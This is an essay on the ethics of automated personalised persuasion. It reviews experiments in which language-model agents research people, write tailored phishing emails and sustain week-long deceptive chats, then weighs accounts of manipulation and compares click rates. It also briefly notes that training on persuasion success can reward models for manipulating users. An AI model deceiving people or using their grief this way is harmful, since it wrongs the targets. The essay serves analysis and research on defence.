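# The ethics of automated personalised persuasion and social engineering

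## What social engineering is and what automation changes

Social engineering is getting people to act or reveal something, usually by deception or pressure, in order to gain access, money or information. A caller who pretends to work in the IT department and asks an employee for a password is doing this, as is a swindler who courts someone online for two months before recommending an investment. In computer security, the term separates attacks that go through people from attacks that go through software. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a narrow definition, tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, and a wider one that adds fraud and unauthorised access. The wider one fits the subject better, since in some of the most damaging scams the victim sends money and never gives up a password.

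Phishing is social engineering by a message that pretends to come from a trustworthy sender. In NIST's *phishing* entry, the supposed sender is typically a legitimate business or a reputable person. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, for instance by mentioning a project they are working on. Both depend on a pretext, an invented story that makes the deceptive message seem legitimate. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a campaign, whether people or machines write the messages. A target is anyone to whom the operator addresses a message, whether or not the message succeeds.

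A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write and converse. When developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a mail program and let it work through many steps by itself, they call it an agent. *Large Language Models Can Be Used To Effectively Scale Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Hazell, 2023) describes an early demonstration in which a model used background from Wikipedia to write individual phishing emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at about 14 seconds per email. Nobody sent those emails, but other researchers have since sent similar ones to real people and let a model carry on the conversation.

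### A campaign with a person at every step

*Social Engineering Attack Framework* (Mouton, Malan and colleagues, 2014) divides a campaign into six phases, expanding a four-phase cycle by the former hacker Kevin Mitnick. In its running example, a man wants to get onto an organisation's network. He chooses a help-desk employee who knows the wireless password, looks into the employee's past, and gets in touch as an old school acquaintance. After chatting for a while, he asks to use the wireless to send an email, and the employee gives him the password.

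Even in this small deception, the man makes several decisions about one particular person. He picks which employee to approach, judges when he has learned enough, and chooses a story this employee will believe, adjusting it as he hears the answers. In the framework he also "primes" the target, which means bringing on a useful emotional state, such as sadness, before making the request. If the approach fails, he can go back and do more research. He may also work towards his real target through other people, as *The Attack Cycle*, a guide from the Social-Engineer organisation, describes.

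Mouton and colleagues call the last phase the debrief. In it, the operator returns the target to a normal state of mind. The motive is mostly selfish, because a calm target is less likely to think over what has just happened. But they also mention that skipping the debrief can lead to feelings of inadequacy, depression and even suicide. Their example is a 2012 case in which an Australian radio show deceived hospital staff into giving out information about a member of the British royal family.

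A human con artist can exercise situational judgement, meaning he can notice what matters morally about one target's circumstances and change course or stop because of it. If he learns that the employee he is targeting lost her mother last week, he may well go ahead, but he has to decide to do so.

### The same campaign with a system at every step

In an automated campaign, a system writes and adapts the messages without a person deciding about each target. Three research teams have built systems that together cover most of such a campaign, from researching the target to the last reply, though none covers all of it. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, built a tool that researches people, writes to them and records the outcome, and tested it on 101 volunteers. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale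 Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a similar pipeline on the staff of a German university. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, built an agent that holds a conversation for a week.

**Choosing the targets.** With automation, people still set the goal and the rule for getting onto the list, but nobody has to decide that a particular person should be a target. Heiding and colleagues' tool takes in a list of names. Czybik and colleagues collected addresses from staff directories and departmental websites, and guessed others by combining common names. An employee on sick leave is on the list, like everyone else, because their address was public.

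To research a target, the agent searches the web, reads, stops when it has enough material (usually after two to five sources) and writes a profile. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compiled four such profiles by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which took them an average of 23 minutes each. In 4% of cases, the automated profile described the wrong person. When the process is automated, no human decides whether the agent has found the right person, when to stop searching, or whether to leave out something it found. A human investigator who sees an illness mentioned on a personal page has to choose, however quickly, whether to use it, but the agent adds it to the profile unless someone has written a rule against that beforehand.

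**Choosing a story.** Czybik and colleagues drew up five kinds of academic business, such as conference invitations and training courses, and invented senders to go with them. A model, rather than a person, then matched a sender to each employee and picked the topic.

Writing each email by hand took Heiding's team another ten minutes. In the automated version, a model wrote each email from the recipient's profile, following general instructions that people had drafted, so no person decided to send those particular words to that recipient.

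Both teams had people review some or all of the messages, but for different purposes. In one of Heiding and colleagues' four groups, reviewers could correct the machine's work before each email went out, to make it more credible and more relevant to its reader. They changed the research in 8% of cases and the text in 48%, mostly by a word or two. Czybik and colleagues read every email to catch offensive, harmful or controversial content, and removed four. Both arrangements can be called "human in the loop", but only the second was meant to protect recipients, and its reviewers checked the text without asking how the recipients were doing.

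**Answering replies.** The email experiments ended once a recipient clicked. Gressel and colleagues tested a longer exchange, in which an agent chatted over WhatsApp for seven days with people who believed it was human, and 22 participants completed the study. The agent answered messages as they came and kept summaries of earlier days. After a long silence, a separate call to a model assessed whether the participant seemed open to more conversation or had already signed off, and the agent wrote again only if they seemed open. This was meant to keep the participant engaged without seeming intrusive, which scammers' own playbooks also recommend. After several evenings of confidences, a human correspondent would face the question of whether to continue at all, but the agent's daily agenda did not include that question. Gressel and colleagues addressed it with keyword alerts, twice-daily human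 review of the chats, and rules for stopping. Automating the replies did not rule out supervision, but people had to add it.

**Adapting.** A human operator notices which tactics work and has to live with knowing why. Heiding and colleagues' tool gives every target an individual link, logs who follows it, and uses the results to revise its templates and strategies. In their experiments people still wrote the model's instructions, although the design allows a model to take that over. This process leaves out the decision about whether to keep using a tactic that works. If frightening messages worked best on anxious people, the log would show more clicks but not that the messages had frightened anyone.

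As for the debrief, neither email tool has one built in. The volunteers received an explanation afterwards because the researchers owed them one.

People still make decisions in an automated campaign. Someone chooses the goal, the rule for selecting targets, the instructions and the measure of success. But these decisions are general and come earlier. A person can make all of them, conscientiously or maliciously, without thinking about any individual target.

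### Criminals, testers and lawful persuaders

The operators who can use such systems vary widely in how well they can justify what they do. Criminals have the weakest justification, but the way they work complicates any simple contrast between attentive people and unaware machines. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, scams that build an intimate relationship by text message and then steer the victim into a fake investment. Many of the people typing the messages are trafficking victims who work from scripts, under quotas and threats of violence. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% only made contact and built trust, and senior specialists took over to get the money. The syndicate is the operator in such a case, and the worker at the keyboard has little freedom to spare a target.

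These workers judge each target individually. They drop people who have little money or keep voicing doubts, and they concentrate on those who seem lonely and trusting, so human judgment makes things worse for the most vulnerable.

How far criminals have automated is harder to establish. In late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish their prose and draft replies from the chat history. None reported a fully automated scam, and insiders said this was because trafficked labour was still cheaper. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a paper on disrupting scam systems, describes a shift since then from isolated phishing messages to automated pipelines that look up victims and sustain conversations across channels. Many real campaigns are probably partly automated, with a worker pasting the victim's message into a model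 and copying out its answer.

Authorised testers and researchers also deceive people, but within limits that someone has approved. An authorised test is simulated social engineering that an organisation commissions against its own staff. Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment within one such test, the university's routine phishing training, which its administration and staff committee had approved. Employees were briefed a week before the first emails, and anyone who clicked landed on a page of advice. Heiding and colleagues instead recruited volunteers individually and falsely told them to expect targeted marketing emails. The university therefore agreed on behalf of employees who knew that some test was coming, while Heiding's volunteers agreed for themselves, but to something other than what they got. It isn't obvious which form of consent is better.

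Political campaigns, advertisers and charities are lawful persuaders that normally write under their own names and want something they can openly ask for, such as a vote or a purchase. Like social engineers, they study their audience, choose a message to suit it and keep what works, and some scholars see the two practices as related. In a 2022 book reviewed in Technology and Society, Robert Gehl and Sean Lawson trace the history of the mass persuaders who created public relations in the twentieth century and of the hackers who talked their way into telephone and computer systems. They argue that the two traditions have merged into "masspersonal" social engineering, and they count Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, among its practitioners.

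The comparison is fair as far as technique goes, but it doesn't show that an advertiser who tailors an honest message commits the same wrong as a con artist. Manipulation is influence that works by something other than giving a person good reasons, and philosophers disagree about where it begins. Heiding and colleagues blur the distinction between honest and fraudulent messages when they remark that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. A phisher may invite a biologist to join a project in the same words as a recruiter whose project is real, but only the phisher is lying about who is writing and what is on offer, whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

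### Automation, personalisation and scale

Discussions of "AI phishing" tend to conflate automation, personalisation and scale, which can occur separately. A campaign is automated if no person decides about each target, and personalised if each message fits its recipient. Its scale is the number of people it reaches. *Digital deception* (Schmitt and Flechais, 2024) sorts the effects of generative AI on social engineering into realistic content, targeting and personalisation, and automated infrastructure. It doesn't list scale separately, perhaps because scale seems to come with the infrastructure. The scam compounds, however, reached scale by recruiting and coercing people.

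Bulk email is automated but not personal, because software sends it to everyone without anyone considering the individual recipients. Scam compounds target people personally and on a large scale, but rely on human workers to do it. The experiments by Czybik and colleagues and by Gressel and colleagues combine these features in other ways.

| Campaign | Who composes the messages | Tailored to the target? | Number of targets |
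|---|---|---|---|
| Password-reset email to university staff | A person, once for everybody | No | 2,166 |
| Survey invitation to university staff | A model, once for everybody | No | 2,165 |
| Hand-made spear phishing | One senior researcher | Yes | 100 |
| Automated spear phishing | A model, for each recipient | Yes | 3,310 |
| Week-long WhatsApp conversation | A model, reply by reply | Yes | 22 |
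| Romance-baiting compound | Workers with scripts and AI help | Yes | Dozens at once per worker |

The WhatsApp agent is a useful case because it is automated and highly personal but affects very few people, so anything objectionable about it cannot come from its scale. A human wrote the password-reset email, which went to more than two thousand addresses and reached 1,918 of them, so mass deception can be troubling without a machine author. Anyone who objects to automated spear phishing should therefore specify whether they object to the use of personal information, the absence of anyone who considers the target, or the number of people affected.

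The biggest change language models have made is to reduce the work needed to have all three together. At the half-hour or so that Heiding's team needed per target, one person would take about 28 working years to write a hundred thousand tailored emails. An automated system isn't limited by a person's working hours.

An employee might open an email about a research project that does not exist. In one case, a con artist spent half an hour writing it. In another, an automated system wrote the same words, and no human read them before the employee did. In a third, the system also wrote to a hundred thousand other people, with a different story for each. The employee reads the same message and stands to lose the same things in all three cases. Does it matter morally that a machine wrote the message, or that the machine also wrote to a hundred thousand others?

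## When personalised influence is wrong

Whether it matters that a machine wrote a message depends partly on what is wrong with the message when a person writes it. Suppose Marta works at the university, and her mother died this spring after some weeks in a hospice. Four people now want fifty pounds from her.

A hospice fundraiser writes to Marta, explains how much night nursing fifty pounds buys, encloses the accounts and asks her to give. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines as offering someone reasons they can think about and evaluate. If a swindler sends her the same letter in the hospice's name and keeps the money, he deceives her, because he gets her donation by making her believe it will go to the hospice.

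Another fundraiser, who really does work for the hospice, knows that Marta was abroad when her mother died. He keeps mentioning the nights her mother spent alone, until Marta pays to stop feeling guilty. Nothing he says is false, and she is free to refuse, but most people would call this manipulation. Finally, a thief threatens to publish her mother's stolen medical file unless Marta pays. This is coercion, because he has limited her options so that paying seems the only rational one.

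Most phishing is wrong because, like a swindler's letter, it relies on a lie, and we don't need a theory of manipulation to condemn that. Such a theory is useful when there is no lie, as with a guilt-tripping fundraiser or a political campaign that writes under its own name. It also helps when the lie is only part of the wrong, as in a romance scam that exploits someone's loneliness for weeks before mentioning money.

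The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned evidence review, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". It contrasts this with rational persuasion, where honest arguments lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. At one point the report instead uses the phrase "awareness or consent". Marta understands what the guilt-tripping fundraiser is doing but never agreed to it, so he isn't manipulating her under the main definition, though he may be under the other wording.

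### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open, and explains why people feel played when they discover they have been manipulated. On this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation among several.

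On this account, hidden influence undermines autonomy because it can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen and make them act for reasons that aren't their own. The harm is to how people make decisions, so even secretly steering a friend towards a healthier diet does some harm. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation always carries this harm but isn't always wrong, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

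A second group of accounts holds that manipulation works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, whether or not the person notices. Current AI research often conflates this idea with covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, and as obscuring the influencer's intentions or using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past deliberate scrutiny.

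In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose the method. On his account, someone manipulates when they try to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. He first called this carelessness, and later indifference, because manipulators often plan very carefully. A car dealer may sincerely believe that the buyer has good reason to buy the car. He still manipulates if he picks his sales talk because it works, and would have picked it even if it showed the buyer none of those reasons.

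Klenk compares manipulation to Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit. Unlike a liar, who wants to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator doesn't have to want to mislead anyone.

### Testing the accounts on three messages

The guilt trip is one test case. In a second, the hospice sends Marta a truthful appeal on the evening of her mother's birthday, because its records show that bereaved relatives donate most on such evenings. In a third, it selects its published figures about nursing in her town and sends them to her in a fact sheet that a non-clinician can follow.

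| Account | Guilt trip | True appeal, timed for grief | Tailored fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if Marta doesn't see the tactic | Yes, if she can't easily see why it came that evening | No, since it exploits no weakness |
| Bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in reasoning | Usually | Yes, if grief distorts her judgement of the request | No |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if the fundraiser cares only about what works | Yes, if the hospice chose the evening only because it works | Depends on why the hospice chose those facts |

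Guilt trips are the hardest case for the hidden-influence account. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She feels guilty and cancels, although he doesn't hide his tactic. In another of Klenk's examples, a worker openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, into drinking again so that she will lose a promotion. Ordinary usage also seems to support Klenk's view that manipulation need not be hidden. The summary of Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) lists emotional blackmail and nagging, which people do openly, among everyday examples.

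Susser and colleagues reply that they suspect open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at the hidden kind, and that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can take this into account like any other influence. That may be true of a clumsy salesman, but it doesn't fit the father, who isn't trying to hide anything, or a daughter who sees what he is doing and gives in anyway.

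Klenk's other objection is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation when the target spots it, even by luck. Whether anyone has been manipulated then depends on how alert the target is, which can make failing to notice look like the target's fault. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also encourages the easy remedy of training potential victims and leaving operators alone. Organisations often respond to phishing this way, putting much of their effort into teaching staff to be suspicious. Susser and colleagues themselves say that notifying people isn't enough, because they would also need to understand who is manipulating them and how. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

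Hiddenness therefore seems to be common in manipulation and to make it worse, but not to be necessary for it. However, Klenk's own account applies less clearly to the father than he suggests. In Barnhill's story, the father thinks guilt is the appropriate response. He might say that the effect on her parents is a reason for his daughter to stay at home, and that he was pointing it out to her.

The hospice's timed appeal contains only true statements, and a donor might well be grateful for it. Susser and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements appear only to people thought to be depressed, and only at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. They condemn this as manipulative because the advertisements work covertly.

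The hospice's appeal to emotion isn't enough to condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists a more precise tactic, inducing an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. Grief might do this to Marta if it makes a gift feel like a debt to her mother that evening. But grief might also help her see clearly what hospice care is worth. We would have to know which of these happened to tell whether the hospice bypassed her reasoning, and its records show only that she gave. The indifference account is easier to apply here because it depends on why the hospice picked that evening, which the hospice knows.

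The view that manipulation works by bypassing reason faces wider problems too. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people accept most of what others tell them without deliberating, and that this is usually fine. A passenger who shouts a warning isn't doing anything wrong either, even if the driver reacts without deliberating. Charm and peer pressure can also be manipulative without clearly bypassing anyone's reason. Defining manipulation as "exploiting weaknesses" is more promising, but it requires some view of which tendencies are weaknesses, since trusting a doctor, for example, isn't one.

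**The fact sheet** looks harmless, and the first two accounts in the table treat it that way. Susser and colleagues say that purely informational nudges, such as nutrition labels, aren't manipulative because they help people slow down and make more informed decisions. On the indifference account, whether the sheet is manipulative depends on how the hospice chose the facts. The hospice was persuading Marta if it asked what she would need to know, but manipulating her if it tried forty fact sheets and kept the one that brought in the most money, even though both methods might produce the same sheet.

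Critics may object that on this view nearly all selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts that much of it may be. He uses "manipulative" to describe influence, not to condemn it, and thinks parents often manipulate young children permissibly. This answer is consistent, but if the word covers a parent coaxing a toddler into a coat, calling a campaign manipulative gives us at most a reason to look closer, and doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with it.

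### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

On the hidden-influence account, manipulators act intentionally, and most philosophers agree. An automated campaign may have no intentions of its own, and the people who run it may never have thought about a particular target or tactic. Klenk deals with this by talking about functions. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, and this explains its design even if no individual designer set out to trap anyone. His work on recommender systems, which choose what people see next on sites such as YouTube, supplies most of the following argument:

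An influence is manipulative if its function is to change what someone does, thinks or feels, and the aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain the influence's form.

Premise 2: A system can have such a function without having intentions, because what people optimise it for explains what it produces.

Premise 3: A system optimised only for effect keeps whichever messages bring more clicks, replies or payments, and drops the rest.

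Premise 4: In such a system, a message's capacity to reveal reasons makes a difference only when revealing reasons happens to work.

Conclusion: Such a system manipulates people by design, whatever its messages contain.

The argument is more or less valid, but the word "only" in the third premise narrows it considerably. A language model that writes one email on request has not been selected for its effect on the recipient. Its developers trained it to predict text and then, usually, to be helpful and honest. The premise fits better when a campaign has a feedback loop, as with the spear-phishing tool that logs clicks and uses them to revise its templates. It also fits some models directly. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which training models on whether they convinced the user made them more persuasive, and add that ordinary training on human ratings may accidentally reward manipulation.

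Klenk once suggested, more broadly, that most AI systems may be unable to aim at revealing reasons at all, because they can't comprehend causality, let alone the relation between a reason and what it supports. This argument looks much weaker now that models can set out the case for and against a decision in detail. It also misses what matters on his own account, since a system may identify Marta's reasons very well and still choose its messages by how much money they bring in. Klenk himself warns that counting all generative AI as manipulative would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

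#### Systems that persuade with facts

The optimised system might give people accurate information because that works best. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, discusses a human version taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician gives her voters good arguments only because she thinks this will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still, in a sense, manipulating them, since she would switch to something else if it worked better.

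Klenk's two tests for indifference give different results here. The first is whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. The politician would have, as long as it still won votes, so she counts as manipulating. The second, which he suggests as a practical test for AI systems, is whether the actual message matches the one a sender would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. If the politician's arguments really are the best ones, the two messages match and she passes.

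The practical test seems closer to what matters to the person who receives the message. A voter who gets sound, relevant and complete arguments has what she needs to decide for herself, and it is hard to say how the politician's motive has wronged her this time. But she has no assurance that the politician will be honest next time, because that depends on whether honesty is still useful.

There is also less reason to expect an optimised system to give all the relevant facts. Every figure on Marta's fact sheet could be correct while the system leaves out the hospice's large reserves because versions that mentioned them raised less money, even though no one told it to mislead her. Experiments show that models can change people's beliefs, including belief in conspiracy theories, largely by supplying information, but the accuracy of each sentence doesn't guarantee a fair selection of facts. Someone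 who knows what could have been included has to check the selection separately.

#### The reply that only the operator manipulates

Another objection is that machines are just tools. If a con artist uses a model to write to Marta, he is the manipulator, and the model no more manipulates her than a forger's pen commits fraud. This seems right for ordinary phishing, where Klenk himself grants that the operator clearly intends to trick people.

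*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Pepp, Sterken and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the reply works less well. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm shows users extremist videos and advertisements for guns, because both fascinated and horrified users keep watching. The engineer neither wanted nor foresaw this. Someone may have manipulated these users, but the engineer didn't, at least not intentionally.

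A lawful campaign could use people's grief without anyone choosing to do so. For example, a hospice might ask a system simply to raise more money, and the system might learn to write to bereaved people on birthdays. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we can still impute intention to an AI system from the intentions of its designer or user, from the product's intended purpose, or from its foreseeable effects. This may be a sensible rule for courts, but it stretches the meaning of "intention", because someone can foresee an effect, or fail to foresee one they should have, without intending it.

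The indifference account does not need this. A hospice that never asks how the system raises the money is itself indifferent to whether donors see any reason to give, so both the hospice and the system can count as manipulators. Saying that the system manipulates Marta need not excuse the hospice, because who is responsible for the manipulation is a separate question.

#### Manipulation in the influence itself

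Pepp and colleagues define manipulation without reference to intentions. They call a feature or behaviour manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency partly explains why it is there. The second condition rules out accidents. In their example, Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and suddenly longs to drink. The stranger has bypassed Daniel's reason but hasn't manipulated him, because the effect on Daniel doesn't explain the stranger's appearance. The extremist videos do meet the second condition, since they are in the feed because of their effect on viewers.

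On this account, the birthday appeal is manipulative if the system keeps the timing because grief makes donors decide less carefully. The complete fact sheet is not manipulative, however heavily someone optimised it, because it works through the reader's reasoning. Pepp and colleagues therefore give a more reassuring answer than Klenk about systems that persuade with facts. But their account still faces the old difficulty of explaining what it means to bypass someone's reason, and trust in testimony is as much a problem for it as before.

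In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated and focuses on the latter. He proposes that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. Klenk argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong with it if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, and that Othello could complain about how he came to believe it even if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

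This proposal fits the case of the employee and the email about the non-existent research project quite well. Her belief comes from the same mistreatment whether a con artist or a system wrote the email, so the machine's lack of intentions is no defence. The proposal assumes we already know what people are owed, so it can't settle a dispute about whether the birthday appeal is unjust. But it does show that we can ask what happened to the target without first deciding what kind of mind, if any, is behind the message.

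### When tailoring is the problem

A doctor explaining a heart operation to a plumber might talk about valves and pressure. If she knows he is frightened of the anaesthetic, she might deal with that first and watch his face to see whether it has helped. She is using personal information, addressing an individual fear and adapting to his responses, as a good con artist does. But suppose a scammer finds a woman's obituary online and writes to her daughter under a pretext involving the hospice. He chooses that pretext because a grieving daughter is less likely to check it.

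The obvious difference is that the sender lies, but there are others. Susser and colleagues distinguish influence that exploits a weakness from influence that tries to correct it. The doctor addresses the fear so that her patient can think about the operation, while the sender needs Marta's grief to get in the way of her thinking. The patient also told the doctor about his fear, or let her see it, so that she could treat him well, whereas the sender took information from an obituary that Marta's family had published to tell people about a death.

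Another test is whether the influencer could explain the tailoring to the target without spoiling its effect. The doctor could say, "I started with the anaesthetic because I know it worries you," and probably reassure her patient further, but the sender could not tell Marta why he chose the hospice. Passing this useful test doesn't make an influence innocent, because the guilt-tripping fundraiser's method works even when Marta sees through it.

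Emotion alone doesn't separate acceptable influence from wrongful influence either. Suppose the doctor reminds a smoker that his father died of the same disease at 58. She is deliberately using a grief she knows about, but the death is evidence about his own risk, and he has reason to take it seriously. If she waits until the day after the funeral to say it, because he will agree to anything then, her conduct is closer to the sender's, even though she wants him to live. On Susser and colleagues' view, she then harms his autonomy, and the question is whether the benefit to his health justifies that harm.

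Advertisers defend tailoring by saying that people like it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2019 that if people are going to see ads, they want them to be relevant, and that Facebook therefore has to understand their interests. This argument has some force for tailoring ads to people's interests, but it doesn't justify tailoring them to people's weaknesses, which the same data can reveal.

In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described an ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used such information to target advertisements, but Susser and colleagues note that it did not deny that it could.

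A shop that displays a high "original" price relies on a general human tendency, so it doesn't need to know anything about Marta. But somebody or something has to find out about her grief before a sender can use it, and she might reasonably object to that search even if the sender never writes to her.

Klenk and Jongepier (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call personalisation an "aggravating factor" that can make manipulation more effective, morally worse, or harder to avoid and contest. This seems right, since the example of the doctor shows that tailoring isn't wrong in itself. The evidence that personalisation makes messages more persuasive is mixed, but it can make them harder to contest even when it doesn't make them more persuasive. If everyone in Marta's office gets the same manipulative letter, they can compare notes and complain together, but if each gets a different one, Marta may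 never learn that hers was part of a campaign.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong, and personalisation bears on them differently. On Kantian grounds, manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their situation. A system's detailed profile of Marta might contain information about her situation that she lacks, which weakens the welfarist argument to the extent that it relies on the outsider's ignorance. But information about what is good for Marta helps her only if the system uses it for her benefit, and a system that selects messages by how much she pays is not designed to do that. The Kantian objection is unaffected, because a better-informed manipulator still takes the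 decision away from her.

A bereavement service could use the same obituary to write to Marta in the same week and mention her mother by name. She might find this intrusive. But if the service says how it found her and offers help that she can consider and decline, it responds to her grief without relying on that grief to cloud her judgement.

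## Machine-written and human-written phishing compared

Marta has the same complaint about a deceptive email whether a con artist or an automated system wrote it, but in practice the two write different emails. If machines wrote far more convincing messages than people do, automation would be a reason to worry even in a campaign with ten targets, while if they wrote far worse ones, much of the worry would be premature. Researchers usually test this by sending people harmless phishing emails and comparing click rates, the share of recipients who follow the link.

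Two experiments with tailored emails seem to give opposite results. Heiding and colleagues sent one email to each of 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for an adapted piece of ordinary spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that the team's tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for the tool's emails with human corrections. On these figures, the tool is as good as a human expert, and human corrections add almost nothing.

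Czybik and colleagues sent messages to about 7,700 employees of a German university. The click rate was 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for those personalised by a machine, and 24.2%, more than twice the machine's rate, for those personalised by a person.

| | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university employees |
|---|---|---|
| What recipients expected | Targeted marketing emails | A phishing exercise at some point |
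| What the human wrote | One text for the whole group | A separate text for each person |
| Model that wrote the emails | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A fine-tuned version of Phi-4 |
| Clicks on generic messages | 3 of 26 | 144 of 3,653 |
| Clicks on human-written targeted messages | 13 of 24 | 24 of 99 |
| Clicks on machine-written targeted messages | 14 of 26 | 330 of 3,177 |
| Clicks on machine-written, human-corrected messages | 14 of 25 | Not tested |

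The employee figures in the table count only delivered emails, which gives a click rate of 10.4% for the machine-written ones. The paper's published rate of 10.0% is a share of emails sent, although its other headline rates are shares of emails delivered.

### How much the small groups can show

Fourteen volunteers clicked on the fully automated emails and fourteen on the corrected ones. The click rates differ, at 54% and 56%, only because the first group had 26 members and the second had 25.

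With groups this small, the percentages are very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true rates that fit the observed clicks reasonably well. It runs from 35% to 71% for the automated emails and from 35% to 72% for the expert email. The observed click rates differ by less than half a percentage point, but the interval for that difference runs from the automated emails doing about 28 points worse to doing about 27 points better. The 14-point human lead among the German employees falls well within that range.

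The two experiments contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. Heiding and colleagues describe the automated emails as performing "on par" with those of human experts, but their study failed to find a difference and could have detected only a very large one. They chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and it was enough to distinguish 54% from 12%. To estimate the difference between human and machine to within ten percentage points either way, they would have needed about 190 people in each group.

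The German experiment estimates the machine's rate much more precisely (an interval of 9.4% to 11.5%) than the rate for human-personalised emails (roughly 17% to 34%), because the human group was far smaller. Even the bottom of the human range is well above the machine's rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the human lead. The size of that lead is much less certain, and the human emails might have been between about 1.6 and 3.4 times as effective.

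### What the human writers did

In these experiments, "human expert" covers two very different jobs. Heiding and colleagues, some of whom specialise in phishing, wrote a single expert email themselves. It invited students from any discipline to join a research project, so it suited everyone in the group. They call this semi-personalised, meaning the writer knows roughly where people study or work. The tool, by contrast, tried to mention each person's own projects and interests.

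Their experiment therefore compares a good circular with individually tailored emails. No group received emails from an expert who had researched each volunteer and written to them separately, as a human spear phisher does, so the experiment doesn't show how well that would have worked. The circular also had an unusually convenient audience, and the team doubt that it would work on a larger and more mixed one.

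The human-written emails' 54% click rate, which the machine matched, is harder still to interpret because it depends partly on a formatting error. In 11 of the 24 copies, the link extended past its intended text and covered the rest of the email. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The larger link may have been easier to notice, or the mistake may have made the sender seem human. With so few people, the difference may also be due to chance.

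The writer in the German experiment worked much more like a con artist. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing spent five minutes reading about each of 100 randomly chosen employees, on no more than five websites, and then two minutes writing each message. The researcher had the same information as the machine and used the same invented senders. This makes the experiment a fairer comparison of authors, because little differs between the two groups except who chose the useful details and wrote the messages.

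The comparison is still with a single author. The interval of 17% to 34% accounts for chance in who received the emails, but not for differences in skill between experts. Together, the two experiments tested one human-written text and one human writer, which is weak evidence for any general claim about how well people can write phishing messages.

### What the machines had to work with

The automated tool in the volunteer experiment had several advantages. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o to research people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the emails, both among the leading models of 2024. The volunteers had stated their university and field when they signed up, which made even people with common names easy to identify. The tool's instructions had been refined through long testing and drew on published research about persuasion, so even the "fully automated" emails contained a good deal of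 human expertise, supplied once and in advance.

Czybik and colleagues started with only an email address and read the first five search results. They ran small models on their own hardware, partly because the university's privacy rules required it and partly to imitate an attacker who doesn't want an AI company to see what he is doing. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The team did little to refine the instructions. They regard their click rate as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and in a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT produced noticeably better profiles.

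Their results also show that the machine-written emails worked least well on the employees the system had found out most about, although one would expect a richer profile to produce a better email. They sorted the employees into three groups by how much information the system had found. The click rate was 12.7% in the group with the least information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% in the group with the most.

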